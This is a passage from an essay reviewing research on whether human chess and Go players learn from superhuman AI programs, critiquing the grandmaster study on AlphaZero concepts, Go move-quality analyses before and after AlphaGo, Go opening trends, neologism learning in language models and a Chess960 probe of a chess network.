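|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% → 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% → 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% → 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% → 44% |

In total, 13 of 52 answers were correct before (25%) and 24 of 51 after (47%). The last row is slightly inconsistent, because 7 of 15 is 47%, while the preprint's 44% matches 7 of 16. Using 16 puzzles would change the total after only slightly, to 24 of 52 (46%).

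The second test measured how accurately the players solved new positions without help, which few of the experiments on concepts have done. The players also had to find moves that a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero had missed. If the concepts caused the improvement, this would be a striking example of people learning from a machine's representation.

### What a player learned, and what another did not

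One concept combines quiet moves that improve a player's own pieces with small provocations that weaken the opponent's position. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal to provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn. AlphaZero's plan was then to retreat the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved.

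The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards. In one of the two solved, the right move forced an enemy rook into a passive position. In the other, it stopped a pawn advance and also activated a bishop. Schut and colleagues suggest that the player may have learned the concept. But someone with a constant one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would go from none to at least two about 8% of the time, so among 13 concepts we'd expect about one such result without learning.

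Another concept involves having more space while being behind in material. In the first test, a grandmaster correctly advanced a pawn in front of their own king, but missed a later queen move that was part of AlphaZero's plan. In the second test, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because the opponent could keep the extra material by using a rook. AlphaZero treated that rook as badly placed and kept advancing the pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept, and suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero does to considerations such as king safety. The player may also have needed more than four examples.

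### How strong is the evidence of learning?

All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each was equally likely to improve or get worse. For a player with 12 puzzles in each test, the change in score has a standard error of nearly 20 points. Only the first player's improvement is clearly larger than that.

The team also analysed the 13 concepts separately. Players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit these results give at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be significant (p of about 0.02), but the evidence for it would be much weaker than with the published figure.

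The larger problem is that the study had no control group that only practised, so it can't show that the teaching caused the rise in accuracy. By the second test, players had spent three hours on positions where the natural move was often wrong. They may have learned to distrust their first idea, which would help with any puzzle selected in this way. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, but make the plausible but untested argument that top players are harder to influence because they already search for unexpected moves.

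The experiment with the student networks did have a suitable control, in which students trained on random positions. A similar control for people would not need more grandmasters. Each player could take both tests on six concepts but study AlphaZero's lines for only three. If scores rose equally on all six, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style or the puzzles. A larger rise on the three they had studied would be evidence that they had learned the concepts themselves.

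Another possible explanation is that the two tests differed in difficulty. The team assigned puzzles to them at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept in each test, one set could easily be harder by chance. Giving half the players the tests in the opposite order would have helped, but the team couldn't do this because each player had different concepts.

Scoring players by their agreement with AlphaZero can penalise good judgement and overlook learning. The team did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one drawn position, they acknowledge that several other moves were just as good, and count the puzzle as a failure of their selection method. In another, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called this the wrong choice in practice, because other moves kept the draw safe and gave a human opponent chances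 to go wrong. In the second test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one, perhaps out of habit. Those answers counted as wrong even though the player may have learned something.

Schut and colleagues did not run a delayed test or measure whether the players' games improved. They describe the study as a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger one. The results make it plausible that the best players can learn from examples chosen through a network's representation, but they don't show that the concept vectors were necessary. An hour studying any well-chosen set of AlphaZero's most surprising moves might have worked as well.

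### Would a new word help?

The grandmasters learned from examples alone because the method produces a vector for each concept but no description of what it means. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concepts by linking them to familiar ones, such as space and recapturing pieces. But the network contained 29% of all possible links, so it is hard to tell what a concept means from its links. The team suggests that a truly new concept may need a new word.

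Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) develop this idea in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so existing words often fit a machine's concepts badly. They propose coining words for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

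A later paper by Hewitt and others, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), trains such words from examples. A language model represents each word as a vector. The method adds one vector for the new word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers then ask the model to explain the word in plain English. To check the explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and see whether the model behaves the same way.

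These experiments measure what language models write, and neither paper tests whether people learn a new concept from the explanations. Some of the explanations contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which change the model's behaviour in the intended way but seem to people unrelated to the concept. An explanation can therefore pass the test and still mislead a human reader.

A simple experiment could test whether names help players learn the chess concepts. Two groups would study the same prototypes, but only one group would see a made-up name for each concept. The names would at least tell players which puzzles belong together, which the grandmasters had to guess. Names may not help, since asking students to name a relation did not improve their answers in the earlier experiment with logic programs. But those students had to find the names themselves, and everyday words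 already existed for the relations they were learning.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

The grandmaster study covers four people for a few hours, whereas records of professional Go games cover thousands of players over decades, and those players normally choose their moves without a machine's help. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

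The researchers used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. The analysis adjusts for differences between individual players, so the improvement doesn't just reflect a stronger generation replacing a weaker one.

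Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. This novel move began to appear earlier in games. The values in the table are derived from their regression, with familiar moves before AlphaGo set to zero.

| Average quality, relative to familiar moves before AlphaGo | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
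| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. Novel moves used to be worse than other moves on average, and later they were still slightly worse, so the figures don't show that novelty itself improves play. Calling the other moves "familiar" is also imprecise, because only one move per game counts as novel, and every move after it also belongs to an unprecedented sequence.

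A comparison of before and after has no control group, and many other things could have changed in 2016 and 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that help with this problem. In one, by Choi and others, decisions started to improve when a free program based on the new technology became available in early 2017. The improvement reached half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. In the other, Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to such programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, but it does not isolate their effect completely, because soldiers may also have had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents.

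### Memorised moves or better understanding?

Professionals could have improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, and suggests that players may be copying it. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice. These moves improved too.
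- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, so players could not have memorised the best reply to the whole board. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Moves played just after an opponent had departed from the program's line also improved.
- Novel moves came earlier even when they differed from the program's choice.

These results make it very unlikely that players only memorised complete openings. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of memorisation. Go players learn many standard sequences for one part of the board, called *joseki*, and can use them in games that are otherwise new. Someone who has memorised a program's joseki could play them well after move 21. Players also study how to punish common mistakes, so a good reply to an opponent's deviation may come from memory. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be its second choice,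 or the first choice of another program.

We cannot tell from game records whether a player understood a move or memorised it, because the move is the same either way. Nor can we tell whether players would retain what they learned without the programs, because professionals kept studying with them throughout this period, and their continued good play may depend on regular practice.

### Did openings change for good?

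In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller effect. The variety of openings had fallen to its lowest point in 2012, and it rose only moderately after the new programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. There had been a much larger burst of experiments in the early twentieth century, most of which later disappeared.

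Beheim describes the influence of AI as modest and short-lived. The change in the first two moves does seem modest. But his measure of change, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each year's openings with those of the year before, so it cannot show how long an effect lasts. Suppose 80% of players use opening A and 20% use B, until one year the shares swap and stay that way. The divergence is 0.28 bits in the year of the swap and zero in every later year, although play has changed permanently.

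The two studies also examine different decisions. In Beheim's data, eight pairs of first moves account for 90% of games, and players could keep using them while changing how they play afterwards. Shin and colleagues look at the first 60 moves, so a better choice at move 15 or 40 counts as an improvement even in a centuries-old opening. Beheim also mapped the first 50 moves and found no new groups of openings after AlphaGo, only some expansion of existing ones. Together, the studies suggest that professionals learned to play mostly familiar openings better.

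### Changing the game to remove memorised openings

One way to test for understanding is to use positions that nobody can have memorised. Chess960 creates them by shuffling the pieces on each player's back row at the start of the game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used Chess960 to test a neural network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search. The researchers adapted the method of sparse concept vectors to look for six familiar ideas, such as control of the centre.

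Vectors found on ordinary positions identified these ideas in 77% to 86% of new ordinary positions and in 71% to 77% of Chess960 positions. Accuracy also fell in the network's later layers, often to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers move away from human concepts. The network may instead encode the same idea in a different direction when the pieces start elsewhere. Vectors trained on Chess960 alone reached only 66% to 76% accuracy, possibly because there were just 40 positions per idea. In AlphaZero, by contrast, known strategic themes were easy to detect near the end of the network, though the two studies used different networks and comparisons.

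Lomasov and colleagues tested only the network, but their approach would also work with people. Grandmasters could study AlphaZero's concepts in ordinary chess and then solve Chess960 puzzles that require the same ideas. Success would show that they could apply a concept where memorised openings don't help. This would still be a fairly easy test of transfer, because the rules of play are nearly the same.

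The method is likely to be harder to apply outside games. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether an idea is useful in chess than in science or medicine. AlphaZero is stronger than any human player, and its search supplies thousands of comparisons between better and worse plans. A network that reads medical scans usually has no such search, and doctors might have to wait years to learn whether an unfamiliar pattern in its representation was a sign of disease or an artifact of the scanner. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machine discoveries shaping how people solve problems.
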